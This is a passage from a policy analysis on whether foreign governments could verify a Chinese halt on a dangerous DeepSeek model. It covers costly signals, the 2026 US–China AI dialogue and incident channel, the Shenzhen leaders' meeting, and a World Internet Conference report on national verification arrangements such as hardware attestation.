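They could also disbelieve a halt Beijing had announced. Özcan and colleagues argue that nobody can verify whether developers that have safety frameworks follow them, or whether the frameworks work. This applies to Western companies too, but rivalry between governments makes the suspicion worse. According to AsiaOne, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes that would probably suspect that an announced halt covered only the work Beijing wanted people to see.

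A halt could also end sooner if the US government doubted that DeepSeek had stopped. American developers would then have no reason to slow down in return, and DeepSeek's supporters could tell the leadership that China was falling behind for nothing.

There is a good argument that outsiders should believe a halt that China's top leadership announces publicly. If Xi announced in the People's Daily that DeepSeek had stopped work on a dangerous model, reversing the order would embarrass him. Officials everywhere would treat the article as an instruction, so helping DeepSeek evade the halt would become risky. The company would visibly lose users and business. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an act that would be too damaging for someone who was bluffing. Press control strengthens the signal, because such an article could not appear without the leadership's approval.

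This is convincing for a service that goes offline or a release that never happens, but much less so for training, because Xi could sincerely stop DeepSeek and still let a state laboratory continue in secret. Foreign governments would need some way to check, or at least a regular channel for asking questions.

### The US–China AI dialogue

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, but they have published very little about the talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Beijing had announced the dialogue in May. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The official Chinese summary, in China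 Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), recorded little about AI except that the two teams had discussed it.

Six days later, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the next talks are due in November.

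Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a preview of those talks by the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian. It lists three likely subjects:

- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if it fails to do so
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and bring in more countries

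On the American side, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent also wanted to discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. These topics matter more for a halt than the incident channel does. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, pointed out that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

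Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether the September exchange counts. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, according to a state media headline on Wallstreetcn. The separate November round has not been publicly confirmed. On 8 October a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked when the new mechanism would first meet, referred the reporter to the department in charge, Wallstreetcn also reported. On 10 November Bessent said work on a new round of dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming, and noted that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Abiri's column also treated the November round as upcoming.

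The dialogue could still help a Chinese evaluator. If the two governments agreed on a definition of serious loss of control, a tester at CAICT could cite a threshold that Beijing had already accepted instead of defending their own. A deadline for warning Washington would also force Chinese officials to pass bad news upward quickly. But an official who knew that an incident at DeepSeek would have to be reported to the Americans might prefer not to record it as an incident.

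### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, so on that account the measures did not exist yet.

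The Chinese version sounds less like an agreement. Caixin's headline on the meeting was that China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. That fits what Xi had already said in Shanghai, but it commits neither country to a particular measure. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

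Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Even if both armies kept this promise, it would not restrict what Alibaba could train or publish. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How ready governments are to check

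Like many other countries, China has weak arrangements for outside checks. For the World Internet Conference report, which Beijing-AISI helped to write, researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions in each of 24 countries, such as whether the country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and graded each country on every indicator from S (highest) to D (lowest), treating S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

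Sixteen of the 24 countries reached that level for writing and updating standards. Only seven did so for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling deployment. In verification and compliance as a whole, 36 percent of the grades were S or A, compared with 51 percent for laws and institutions.

China is one of eight upper-middle-income countries in the sample. As a group, these countries have made progress on institutions and monitoring but are weaker on accountability and international coordination. The researchers mention China's rules on generative AI, content labels, human-like chatbots and agents, but decline to rank any country.

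Their criteria would probably overrate China on deployment control. A country can earn an A if it has a filing or licensing requirement, a power to suspend or withdraw systems, and at least one case since 2024 of officials restricting a system. China appears to have all three, but the restricted system could be a face-swapping app, so an A would be poor evidence that anyone could stop DeepSeek. The method also counts only public evidence, so a country that secretly halted a dangerous model would get no credit for it.

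The researchers admit that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's own statements whether it has put its safeguards in place. They propose three levels of checking: reviewing the company's commitments and records, testing how its models behave, and technical verification. The last could include hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence about the software it is running, and audits that protect confidential data.

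Technical verification is the most promising way to confirm that a training run has stopped. Without reading DeepSeek's code, an inspector might be able to establish that the company's chips were not training the halted model. But the researchers only suggest exploring the idea, and their report leaves out military AI. The inspector would also have to know where all the chips were, including any in an undeclared state laboratory.
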